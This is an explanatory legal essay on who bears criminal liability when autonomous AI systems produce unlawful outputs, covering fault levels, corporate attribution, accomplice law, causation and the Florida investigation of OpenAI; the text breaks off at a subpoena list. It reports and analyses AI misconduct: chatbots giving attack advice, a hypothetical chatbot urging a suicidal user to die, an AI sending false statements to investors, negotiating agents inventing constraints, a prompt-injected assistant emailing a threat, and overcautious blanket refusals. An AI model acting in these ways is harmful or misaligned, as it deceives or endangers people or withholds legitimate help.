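# Criminal responsibility for unlawful outputs of autonomous AI systems

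## What a crime requires and why AI outputs are hard to prosecute

Criminal responsibility for the outputs of autonomous AI systems concerns who, if anyone, commits a crime when an AI system produces something that would be criminal if a person produced it. A system is autonomous here if nobody chooses or reviews its particular outputs (the text, images, audio or messages it produces) before they take effect. The developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model and sets its safety measures, and the deployer is whoever runs the model. For the best-known chatbots, one company is both.

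Suppose a man asks a chatbot which gun to use, which ammunition fits it and when a campus is busiest, and kills someone after it answers. Florida's attorney general alleges that a gunman asked ChatGPT similar questions before a 2025 shooting, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). A human adviser who gave the same answers intending to help could be charged as an accomplice to murder. But nobody at the company wrote the answers, read them before the man did, or wanted him to kill, so prosecutors lack a person who both gave the advice and had a guilty mind.

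### Conduct and fault

Most crimes have two parts, a conduct element (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*). The conduct element is the act, omission or result that the offence forbids. An omission counts only where the person had a legal duty to act. Some offences also require proof that the defendant caused a particular result. To convict someone in England of causing death by careless driving, for example, prosecutors must prove that the careless driving caused the death. The fault element is the state of mind or lack of care that the offence requires.

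American lawyers usually rank fault on four levels, which they take from the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute by the American Law Institute. Justice Elena Kagan set them out in descending order of blame in her plurality opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), a short guide for members of Congress, illustrates all four with a glass in a rooftop restaurant above a crowd:

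- Purpose, roughly what English lawyers call intention: a patron throws the glass at someone below, hoping to hit them.
- Knowledge: the patron drops the glass into the crowd without wanting to hit anyone, but practically certain that it will.
- Recklessness: the patron stands the glass on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall and hit someone, and leaves it there.
- Negligence: the patron stands the glass on the ledge without noticing the risk, though a reasonable person would have noticed it.

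A limited number of offences impose strict liability, which means prosecutors need not prove fault for at least one part of the offence. Many of these offences concern things like explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that anyone handling them should expect regulation.

Much of the argument about AI developers concerns the line between recklessness and negligence. To be reckless, a person must be aware of a risk and take it anyway; English courts have applied a similar test since *R v G* in 2003. The harm need not be likely. In Kagan's example, a motorist who speeds through a crowded area may be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. A developer therefore cannot escape a charge of recklessness merely by showing that harmful outputs were rare. Prosecutors would still have to show that the risk was substantial, that nothing justified taking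 it, and that someone was aware of it.

### Why a company can stand trial and an AI system cannot

Prosecutors charge companies even though a company, like an AI system, has no mind of its own. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, recounts the leading American case, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Federal prosecutors charged a railway and its assistant traffic manager with paying illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The railway argued that a corporation could not be criminally liable for what an individual employee had done. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that because corporations act only through their agents, courts can punish them for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their employment and at least partly for the company's benefit.

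English law starts from much the same place. Companies can generally commit any offence, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2022) notes in summarising the Law Commission's work on corporate crime. But because a company acts only through people, prosecutors need a rule of attribution, which counts some person's act or state of mind as the company's. Parliament has recently made attribution easier with a provision, in force since 29 June 2026, that lets prosecutors attribute any offence by a senior manager to the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026) notes that the provision has no compliance defence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the guidance for English prosecutors, warns against charging a company as a substitute for charging the culpable people inside it.

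Unlike a company, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, however capable it becomes, unless legislators grant it some form of legal personality. Its outputs can matter in a criminal court only as evidence against somebody else. Under the ordinary rules of attribution, a crime can be attributed to a company only through a guilty human being, and in the chatbot example there is none.

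### Sampled outputs and measured rates

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in the next. Just Security's guide warns lawyers that a particular output is not necessarily reproducible.

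Developers can make a given kind of reply more or less likely. They select the training data, train the model further on examples of good and bad replies, write standing instructions for it, and add filters that block some requests and answers. But they don't choose its sentences the way an author or a speechwriter does.

Safety tests produce rates for the same reason. A tester runs many conversations on a dangerous subject and counts how many go wrong. If 3 in 1,000 do, the chance that any one such conversation goes wrong is 0.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of $n$ conversations goes wrong is $1 - 0.997^n$, which is about 95 per cent for 1,000 conversations and nearly certain for 10,000. This assumes that real users ask roughly what the testers asked, which may well be false. A developer with such a figure can be practically certain that some harmful answer will reach some user,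 without knowing who the user will be or what the answer will contain.

The criminal law's levels of fault are an awkward fit for a developer who knows that some of a system's outputs will be unlawful. The test for knowledge is practical certainty, but the developer is certain only that unlawful outputs will occur at some rate, and a prosecutor has to prove a particular crime against a particular victim.

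### The Law Commission on liability gaps

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is the fullest official account of the problem in English law. The Commission is the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends changes, but it wrote this paper to start a discussion and made no proposals for reform. The paper's central term is "liability gap", which means that no person or company is liable for the harm an AI system causes, or for its other conduct. The Commission thinks such gaps are more likely with highly autonomous systems, though autonomy doesn't guarantee them.

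The Commission defines autonomy as the ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. Autonomy can make causation harder to prove. When prosecutors must prove that a defendant caused a result, they have to show that it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the output, or that the output was a new event that broke the chain of causation between the developer's work and the harm.

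The Commission illustrates foreseeability with a household robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests but then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The manufacturer might call the injury unforeseeable, but in the civil law of negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. The Commission also worries that every harm from an unpredictable machine might count as foreseeable, because people expect such machines to do unexpected things. Even so, a manufacturer that took all reasonable precautions would not be liable. The example concerns civil law and does not settle the question of criminal responsibility, but it weakens the claim that unpredictability by itself protects a developer. That claim is weaker still if the developer has measured how often a type of output occurs, since it can then hardly call that type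 of output unforeseeable.

The Commission attributes opacity to two causes. Developers keep the details of their models secret for commercial reasons, and even experts with full access often cannot say why a model produced a given output. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, because the same process generates its explanation. This opacity could make causation hard to prove, especially to the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. It may matter less for chatbot advice than for the robot, though. The log records what the chatbot told the user, and if the alleged wrong is that people released a system they knew to be unsafe, it is far more important for a jury to understand what those people knew than how the network works.

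The Commission's analysis matters most to criminal law on the question of fault. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. The Commission imagines a company that leaves all its communication with investors to an AI system. The system starts sending false statements about the company's products because they win more agreements. No employee checks the messages, so no employee knows. Prosecutors would need to prove either that the company knew a false statement was being made or that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. Knowledge looks difficult to prove because the company was aware that the system was making statements but not of any particular one. Prosecutors may also fail to prove recklessness if nobody foresaw the risk or if those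 who did reasonably thought it remote. There would then be no crime, even though investors had lost money because of false statements.

This example depends heavily on two assumptions. The Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements its system sent, which satisfies the conduct element, though a court might not agree. It also assumes that the company's staff knew nothing. At a developer that tests its models and reviews flagged accounts, staff will usually know quite a lot, with that knowledge divided among them.

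Not everyone accepts that there is a serious gap. The Commission cites the legal scholar Mark Dsouza, who thinks criminal law can already cope with AI, at least in the medium term. Matthew Lavy, a barrister who led the drafting of a legal statement on AI harms, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose". Lavy was talking about civil claims, where his argument is strong. In a criminal case, prosecutors can find the person who decided to deploy the system, but they must still prove what that person knew or should have known.

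Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, is more pessimistic about that second half. So many people and departments shape an AI system that it can be hard to identify the critical mistake, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. A general awareness that the system might cause damage may be too vague to count as intent. Negligence does not cover every such case, because it depends on what the particular person could have foreseen. Sachoulidou makes an exception for someone who is legally required to monitor the system and intervene when it becomes dangerous, provided that person has real control. Where nobody could have foreseen the harm, Sachoulidou would rather accept a gap in liability than punish someone just to close it. The Commission also allows for that answer. Much harm already leads to no conviction, and a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes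 for which criminal law imposes liability.

### An invented case

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant and offers it to the public. Before a new version launches, an evaluator records that it gave tactical advice in 0.3% of test conversations about attacks. A reviewer sees a user's account that the company's monitoring has flagged. A product manager knows that an update to the filter will not be ready for the launch. The three never share what they know. A senior vice-president approves the launch based on a summary that omits the 0.3% rate. The assistant then gives the flagged user tactical advice, and he kills someone.

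None of these four people wanted a death, and none knew that this conversation would take place. Recklessness comes closest, but it requires the same person to be aware of a risk and to take it. The evaluator was aware of the risk but had no say in the launch. The senior vice-president took the risk but, going by the summary, was unaware of the failure rate. The reviewer knew about the user but not the test results, and the product manager knew that a safeguard would be missing but not how often the assistant failed. The senior vice-president might be called negligent for not asking about test results, but negligence is not enough for murder, so this would help prosecutors only with an offence for which it is enough.

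Four kinds of rule might still make the company guilty. Attribution treats an employee's act and state of mind as the company's own, and some lawyers would extend it to the assistant's conduct. Aggregation of knowledge treats the company as knowing everything that the evaluator, the reviewer and the product manager knew separately. A failure-to-prevent offence makes a company guilty when someone connected with it commits a listed crime, unless the company proves that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent such crimes. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault on at least one part of the offence, so a legislature could make it a crime for the company's system to produce such advice, whatever anyone at the company knew.

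## What it means to say an output would be criminal from a human

All four rules depend on comparing the assistant with a person. Anyone who argues that the company should answer for the assistant's tactical advice must first say what is criminal about the advice, usually by imagining that a person gave it. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, makes this comparison about the Florida shooting, as has the state's attorney general. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist who has represented a mass shooter, finds it easy to see how a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would be an accomplice to murder.

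Whether an output would be criminal from a human depends on what that person is imagined to know and want. A shop assistant who tells a customer which ammunition fits a gun commits no crime. A friend who gives the same answer after hearing the customer's criminal plan, hoping that it succeeds, is an accomplice if the customer carries it out. A chatbot is perhaps most like someone who has heard the plan, doesn't care how it turns out, and answers because it is their job.

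Sheppard discusses *People v. Lauria* (1967), a Californian case about a man who ran a telephone answering service, knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and charged them the same as everyone else. The appeal court held that knowingly assisting them was not a crime unless he intended to further their prostitution, which prosecutors might have shown by proving that he had a stake in it. Sheppard expects an AI company's developers to raise a similar defence. But prostitution was a misdemeanour, and the court left open whether a supplier's knowledge could be enough to prove intent when the crime is a serious felony. Someone who knowingly advised a mass shooter might therefore be convicted on the basis of that knowledge.

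The comparison also assumes that the same words are equally good evidence of intention whether they come from a person or an AI system. Jurors can't see intention, so they infer it from what people say and do. If a person tells a self-declared gunman when a building will be busiest, jurors will probably infer that the person meant to help him, because people seldom say such things for any other reason. A chatbot gives the same information just as readily to a student who wants to avoid the lunch queue, so its words are much weaker evidence of intention, even if one grants that it can intend anything. The comparison can show that the conduct element is present, but it only assumes the fault element.

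Designers of AI systems can use the comparison for the more modest purpose of setting a goal for an agent's behavior, which does not require deciding who would stand trial. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that AI agents may perform "actions that would be illegal if performed by humans" and discusses designing them to obey the law. The designer must still decide what the agent should count as knowing, for example about a user's plans. Otherwise the agent will refuse harmless requests, such as a question about which ammunition fits a gun.

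### Unlawful content and help with someone else's crime

*Generative AI and criminal law* (Panattoni, 2025) separates content that is itself the subject of an offence, such as an abuse image, from content that helps someone commit another crime, such as advice on obtaining chemicals for a weapon. When the output only helps, there is usually a human criminal already and the question is whether anyone else shares the guilt, but when the output is itself the subject of the offence, there may be no other criminal. Encouraging suicide doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it concerns someone else's act but that act is not a crime. Legislators therefore have to make the encouragement an offence in its own right.

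| Offence | Fault element in English law | Fault element in US law | If no person chose the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent image of a child | For making one: a deliberate act, knowing that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child | For the main federal offences of distributing, receiving or possessing one: knowledge, including of what the image shows | The image remains illegal to keep or share knowingly |
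| Threat | For threatening death or serious harm in a message: intention that someone will fear the threat will be carried out, or recklessness about it | At least recklessness about whether others will view the words as threatening violence | A frightening message, but no offence |
| Soliciting a crime | Intention to encourage it, or belief that it will happen and that one's act will encourage it | Usually, the purpose that the other person commit it | No solicitation; anyone who acts on the request commits their own crime |
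| Helping a crime as an accomplice | Intention to help or encourage it, knowing the facts that make it criminal | Usually, the purpose of making it succeed | Only the main offender is guilty |
| Encouraging suicide | Intention to encourage or assist suicide or an attempt | Varies by state: usually intention, but recklessness where prosecutors charge manslaughter | Usually no offence by anyone |

Child abuse images come closest to being criminal regardless of who or what made them. Panattoni notes that in the European Union, creating content is rarely a crime in itself except for child pornography, including artificial images, whereas terrorist propaganda and non-consensual pornography generally have to be disseminated. Under the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2024) for online services from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, an abuse image remains illegal content whoever reposts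 it, but for many other offences, whether a repost is illegal content depends on what the person reposting it probably had in mind. Still, the appearance of an illegal image does not prove that anyone has committed the offence of making it. If a user asks for a beach scene and the model returns an indecent image of a child, the user didn't know the model would produce it. A user who recognises the image and then keeps it or sends it on is much more exposed to criminal liability.

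Until 2023, some American courts identified criminal threats by asking whether a reasonable person would regard a message as a threat of violence, a test that could also be applied to a chatbot's message. Colorado courts used it in the case of Billy Counterman, who was sentenced to four and a half years in prison for stalking because of Facebook messages he had sent to a musician. Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* reports that the Supreme Court rejected the test by seven votes to two. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, prosecutors must now prove that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the messages as threatening violence. It is therefore no longer enough to ask how a reasonable person would read a chatbot's message when deciding whether it would be criminal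 from a human.

Under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, it is an offence in England to do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide or attempted suicide, with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. The offence does not require a death, and the defendant does not have to know or identify the person encouraged. A developer would therefore have no defence in not knowing which user would receive a harmful message. Its defence would be that it never intended to encourage suicide, because recklessness is not enough.

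American states treat encouraging suicide differently. California punishes anyone who deliberately aids, advises or encourages a suicide. Minnesota had a similar statute, but in 2014 its supreme court struck down the parts about advising and encouraging on free-speech grounds, leaving only the ban on assisting. Massachusetts prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, by text and telephone. They had to prove wanton or reckless conduct, which in Massachusetts can be based on either what the defendant knew or what a reasonable person would have known. The state's highest court upheld Carter's conviction in 2019.

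### Supplying the missing state of mind

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has decided to kill himself, and over the next hour its replies endorse the plan, dismiss his doubts and urge him to go ahead that night. A person who wrote those replies and meant them would commit the English offence of encouraging or assisting suicide. But no employee saw the conversation, and the company's standing instructions to the model forbid such replies.

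The simplest answer is that a chatbot has no guilty mind. Sheppard thinks this is the present law, because software cannot want anything and so can no more be criminally liable than an animal or a young child. The replies would then not be an offence by anyone under the 1961 Act, and since suicide is not a crime, nobody would be guilty of anything unless prosecutors could prove that someone at the company had committed some other offence. In support, Sheppard quotes ChatGPT's statement that it forms no goals when it offers to help, but any model's account of itself is poor evidence. Sheppard is unhappy with the result and suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind where a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still aids it. The column leaves open whom to punish and how.

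In section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK Parliament answered this question for the limited purpose of deciding how online services should judge whether content is illegal. A service must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. If the content comes from "a bot or other automated tool", subsection (7) requires the service to consider the conduct or mental state of the person who may be assumed to control the tool, or of the actual controller if the service knows who that is. Ofcom's explanation is that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences".

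Section 192 helps services carry out duties such as taking down illegal content, and does not make the assumed controller guilty of anything. Ofcom stresses that "reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower threshold than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that a service's judgement has no criminal implications for the user. Many chatbots are outside the Act. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) lists those it covers as chatbots that enable users to interact, search the internet or generate pornographic material.

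The approach also works best for an older kind of bot. Ofcom describes a bot as software that a person has programmed to carry out a specific or predefined task. If such a bot posts a thousand phishing messages, they are good evidence of what its controller wants, because the controller chose them. The controller of the suicidal user's chatbot did not choose its replies. Someone might post those replies on a social network. If the network knows that the controller is a company that forbade such replies, it can hardly infer an intention to encourage suicide. But if it knows nothing about the controller, it may assume that the controller meant what the replies say and infer that intention.

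Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should not look for an actual state of mind in an AI program, but should treat it as having intended whatever results could reasonably be foreseen from what it did. Where an offence requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would instead require those who design, maintain and implement the program to behave reasonably. Courts ask what a speaker actually understood, as in *Counterman*, partly so that fear of prosecution won't silence people who have said nothing unlawful. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to programs, because they have no liberty to protect and cannot fear prosecution.

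In the case of the suicidal user, a jury would then ask whether the company had taken reasonable care over the chatbot's training data, filters, testing and updates. The company's records could help answer that question, unlike the question of what the chatbot wanted.

But Ayres and Balkin also insist that human beings must answer for the program. A developer that risks conviction for carelessness has much the same reason to be overcautious as a speaker who fears punishment. It might make its chatbot refuse every conversation about suicide, including those that help people. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' interests and reply that the law generally protects speech to the same standard whether the focus is on speakers or listeners, but this doesn't address the developer's fear of punishment. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are also mainly matters of civil liability.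 Convicting someone of intentionally encouraging suicide because they tested a product badly would misdescribe what they did. A legislature that wanted to punish such carelessness could create a separate offence for it. The idea would not be entirely new. Ofcom notes that recklessness in Scottish offences usually depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, and Massachusetts allows a similar test for manslaughter.

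### Inferring intention from the system's behaviour

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, would look for an AI system's intention in what it does, using a test from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends an outcome watches for signs of success or failure and adjusts their conduct to make the outcome more likely, whereas someone who merely foresees it does not. They suggest a similar test for knowledge, under which an AI system knows a fact if it reliably behaves as though the fact were practically certain, for example by affirming it when asked and revising its plans if the fact turns out to be false. Recklessness would require the same kind of evidence that the system had registered a substantial risk.

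In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tried to measure such behaviour. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files introduced as part of the experiment. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Courts treat persistence and adjustment as evidence of purpose in people, and Gervais and Nay argue that courts cannot simply dismiss similar behaviour in machines.

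The server trials are weaker evidence than they sound because the researchers supplied the goal. An agent that sticks to an assigned task has not shown that it can form a criminal purpose of its own. The negotiations are more interesting because nobody told the agents to lie. The same would be true if a company told an agent to raise money and it began deceiving investors.

A court considering the suicidal user's case would want to know how the chatbot responded when he hesitated. If he wrote that he might ring his sister, and the chatbot argued against it, returned to the subject after he had dropped it, and tried a new argument when the old one failed, it would come close to meeting Bratman's test. If its replies became hopeful as soon as his did, it was more likely echoing his mood. Investigators could examine this by restarting the conversation from the same point hundreds of times with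 a different message from the user, which is impossible with a human suspect. But this would only show how often the chatbot behaved that way. If it pressed him towards death in 30 runs out of 100, they could not use Bratman's test to determine whether it had intended to do so in the one conversation that mattered.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system causes harm intentionally or as a side effect. Abbott and Sarch imagine a self-driving car that aims to reduce the shadows on the road and hits pedestrians because that removes theirs. They suspect that the car hits people intentionally, as a means to its goal. If a chatbot shaped by training to please its users urged a man to die because agreement pleased him, one could say that it too intended the harm as a means to its goal, or that it aimed only to agree with him and his death was a side effect.

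Even a clear finding of intention would not settle whom to convict. Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute criminal intent to the AI system, because they think punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame. They use its behaviour as evidence of what its deployers could be taken to know. Others would attribute the system's intention to the company, as if it were an employee's.

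### Hallevy's three models

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed the best-known scheme for sorting these possibilities, which consists of three models of liability. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) explains the models with examples.

Under perpetration via another, the AI system is an innocent agent, like a dog whose owner orders it to attack, and the programmer or user who directs it is the perpetrator. If a man sets up a chatbot to torment his former partner into suicide, a court can convict him under this model with no change in the law. The model doesn't cover the company in the suicidal user's case, because nobody there directed the chatbot to do what it did.

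The natural-probable-consequence model makes programmers or users liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of how they built or used the system. Kingston repeats Hallevy's example of a factory robot that classified a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine, killing him. The model adapts a rule about accomplices, who in some American states are liable for further crimes that naturally follow from the one they joined. But a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has not joined any crime. Without that requirement, the model is close to liability for negligence, and Kingston doubts that it could support offences that require knowledge. Legislators and judges have also grown wary of such rules for humans. California abolished the accomplice rule for murder in 2018, and the UK Supreme Court ended a comparable English rule in *R v Jogee* (2016).

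Direct liability makes the AI system itself the offender. Kingston thinks the conduct element is relatively simple to attribute, and conduct alone might be enough to make a self-driving car liable for a strict liability offence such as speeding. For the offence of encouraging suicide, a court would have to find that the chatbot had intention, using something like Bratman's test. Hallevy also raises possible defences, such as something like insanity for a malfunctioning program and something like intoxication for one with a virus.

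Hallevy's *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* presents its three models as working within the current definitions of criminal law. This is hard to accept for direct liability, because an AI system is not a legal person.

### Putting the AI system on trial

Abbott and Sarch are more sympathetic than most sceptics to the idea of trying an AI system, but they still reject it. They focus on cases in which no human is culpable. They start with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online marketplace and bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the ecstasy. That case had obvious people to charge, so Abbott and Sarch imagine another, in which a program is carefully designed and lawfully instructed to buy only class materials for students.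 It unforeseeably learns to order radioactive material, and students die.

Convicting the program might deter developers and owners, who could lose a valuable system, though it would not deter other programs. It would also officially condemn what had happened to the victims. Sceptics reply that some human must always be at fault if one looks hard enough. Abbott and Sarch answer that criminal law would then have to punish every momentary lapse of attention, and investigators would have to search companies for them whenever a machine did harm. They would rather accept that sometimes no individual is guilty enough to convict.

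It is less clear what punishment would consist of. A court might order the system to be reprogrammed, deactivated or destroyed. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, which is a standard one, requires pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant, and Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems feel nothing. They consider whether a system might have interests in the limited sense that a plant does, so that destroying it would be bad for it, but Joel Feinberg and other philosophers deny that anything without beliefs and desires has interests of the relevant kind. As a fallback, Abbott and Sarch propose convicting the system without claiming to punish it.

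With a chatbot, a court would also have to decide what to destroy. The company may be running thousands of copies of the same model, and deleting them all would take the service away from every other user. After a death like the suicidal user's, a prudent company would retrain or withdraw the model anyway, so a court order to do so would be much like a product recall, except that it would come with a criminal conviction.

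Abbott and Sarch conclude that the drawbacks of punishing AI systems are too great. Legislators would have to grant the systems legal personality and rewrite basic requirements of criminal law, such as the rule that a crime needs a voluntary act. Trials could encourage people to see machines as responsible beings, and a legal person created only to bear duties might gradually acquire rights, as American corporations have. Abbott and Sarch prefer creating modest new offences for people and expanding civil liability.

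Hallevy's analogy with companies also has a practical weakness. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without any such person. Making the chatbot a legal person would give investigators no one to question about the suicidal user's death. Legislators could require every AI system to have a responsible human officer, but they would then have to decide what that officer must have known or done to be guilty.

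## Prosecuting a person, and through that person the company

If prosecutors can find a person who used an AI system to commit an ordinary crime, or who helped someone else commit one, they can charge that person under existing law. US and English law then have ways to convict the person's employer too. Existing law reaches quite a few people involved with an AI system, but mostly those who wanted the crime or at least knew about it.

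### Users and blameless instruments

The user is the easiest person to convict. Just Security explains that help from an AI system does not reduce the guilt of the main offender (the principal) any more than help from a human accomplice would. Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the Florida State University shooting, faces two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*), and what ChatGPT told him does not change those charges.

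Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a blameless person is guilty as a principal, as if they had carried out the conduct themselves. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and her five-year-old child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was still guilty of murder. A US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

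Courts hardly need the doctrine for software, because they can treat the system as a tool, like the timer on a bomb. Suppose a blackmailer hides instructions in a web page, and a stranger's AI assistant reads the page and emails a threat to the blackmailer's victim. The blackmailer is guilty of making the threat, but the stranger and the assistant's developer are not. The mother in *Michael* was convicted despite the odd route the poison took, because she had wanted the death all along. That reasoning does not apply when a system produces a threat that nobody wanted.

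### What an accomplice must know and want

A developer's staff usually don't want a user to commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to treat them as accomplices. American courts generally require an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend to facilitate it. Someone who actively takes part, knowing in advance what the crime involves, has that intention. But the Court expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. An employee who knew about a user's plan and let the chatbot go on answering would be in much the same position.

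Just Security compares two prosecutions to show how prosecutors prove purpose. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit wording, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and limited the number of child exploitation reports they sent to the authorities. Two executives pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted three others, though not on every count. FedEx, by contrast, allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress. It treated those pharmacies like any other customer. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove intent, and they dropped the case four days into the trial.

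The guide draws three questions from the comparison: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. A general-purpose chatbot seems similar to FedEx on the last two questions but worse than Backpage on the first, since it may tailor its advice to one person's plan. But detailed help from a chatbot is very weak evidence of what any employee wanted, whereas Backpage's was evidence of intent because employees gave it.

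Federal prosecutors have also said they will be cautious. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told an audience from the digital-asset industry that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, who bring most homicide cases.

English law requires less. An accomplice must intend to help or encourage the principal and must know the facts that make the principal's conduct criminal, but need not want the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a Coal Board weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun for a murder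 can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit.

An accomplice in English law must know roughly what crime is planned. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that others later used to break into a bank. The court held that he had to know they intended a crime of that type. He did not need to know which bank or when, but merely suspecting something illegal was not enough. An employee who reads a user's plan for a shooting and deliberately helps him is therefore plainly at risk of being convicted as an accomplice, but an evaluator who knows only how often the assistant fails in tests is not, because she cannot tell from a failure rate that any user intends a shooting.

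Prosecutors might instead use section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something capable of helping a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help it. This offence better fits a developer who expects some misuse among millions of users. But the developer must believe that a crime will happen, not just that it might, and section 50 gives a defence to people who acted reasonably. Someone who releases a useful product with serious safeguards would have a good chance of succeeding with that defence.

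### When the user's choice breaks causation

Prosecutors can avoid the law on accomplices by charging a developer's staff directly with causing death by recklessness or gross negligence. This has rarely worked against manufacturers. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives had known about the fuel tank's defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

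In *People v. Knoller* (2007), by contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she had ignored repeated warnings to muzzle and train the dogs. Just Security suggests that a developer would need to have ignored similarly specific warnings.

In all three cases, though, nobody chose to kill, whereas a gunman does. English law usually holds that an adult's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a dealer prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the dealer's manslaughter conviction because the man had freely chosen to inject. A developer's lawyers would make the same argument about a user who reads advice and then shoots someone, however foreseeable the shooting was. The argument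 is weaker if the user is a child, seriously ill or deceived, since the choice may then be neither free nor informed.

In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son shot four pupils dead at his school. An appeal court had let the case go to trial because a jury could find the shooting reasonably foreseeable. The parents had provided the gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them a violent drawing he had made. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a company that knew a particular user was planning an attack. It is much harder to apply to a company that knew only its product's failure rate. Another difference is that the Crumbleys, as parents, had a legal duty to control their son.

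Massachusetts treats suicide differently. Its courts accepted that Michelle Carter caused her boyfriend's death because her pressure had overcome his will. A chatbot that wore down a suicidal user might meet that test of causation, but prosecutors would still need a human defendant who was at fault.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) relies on the rule in section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be considered a principal if someone commits or attempts that crime. The rule makes a helper as guilty as the killer, but Florida's standard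 jury instruction also requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed.

Prosecutors issued a subpoena for the following:

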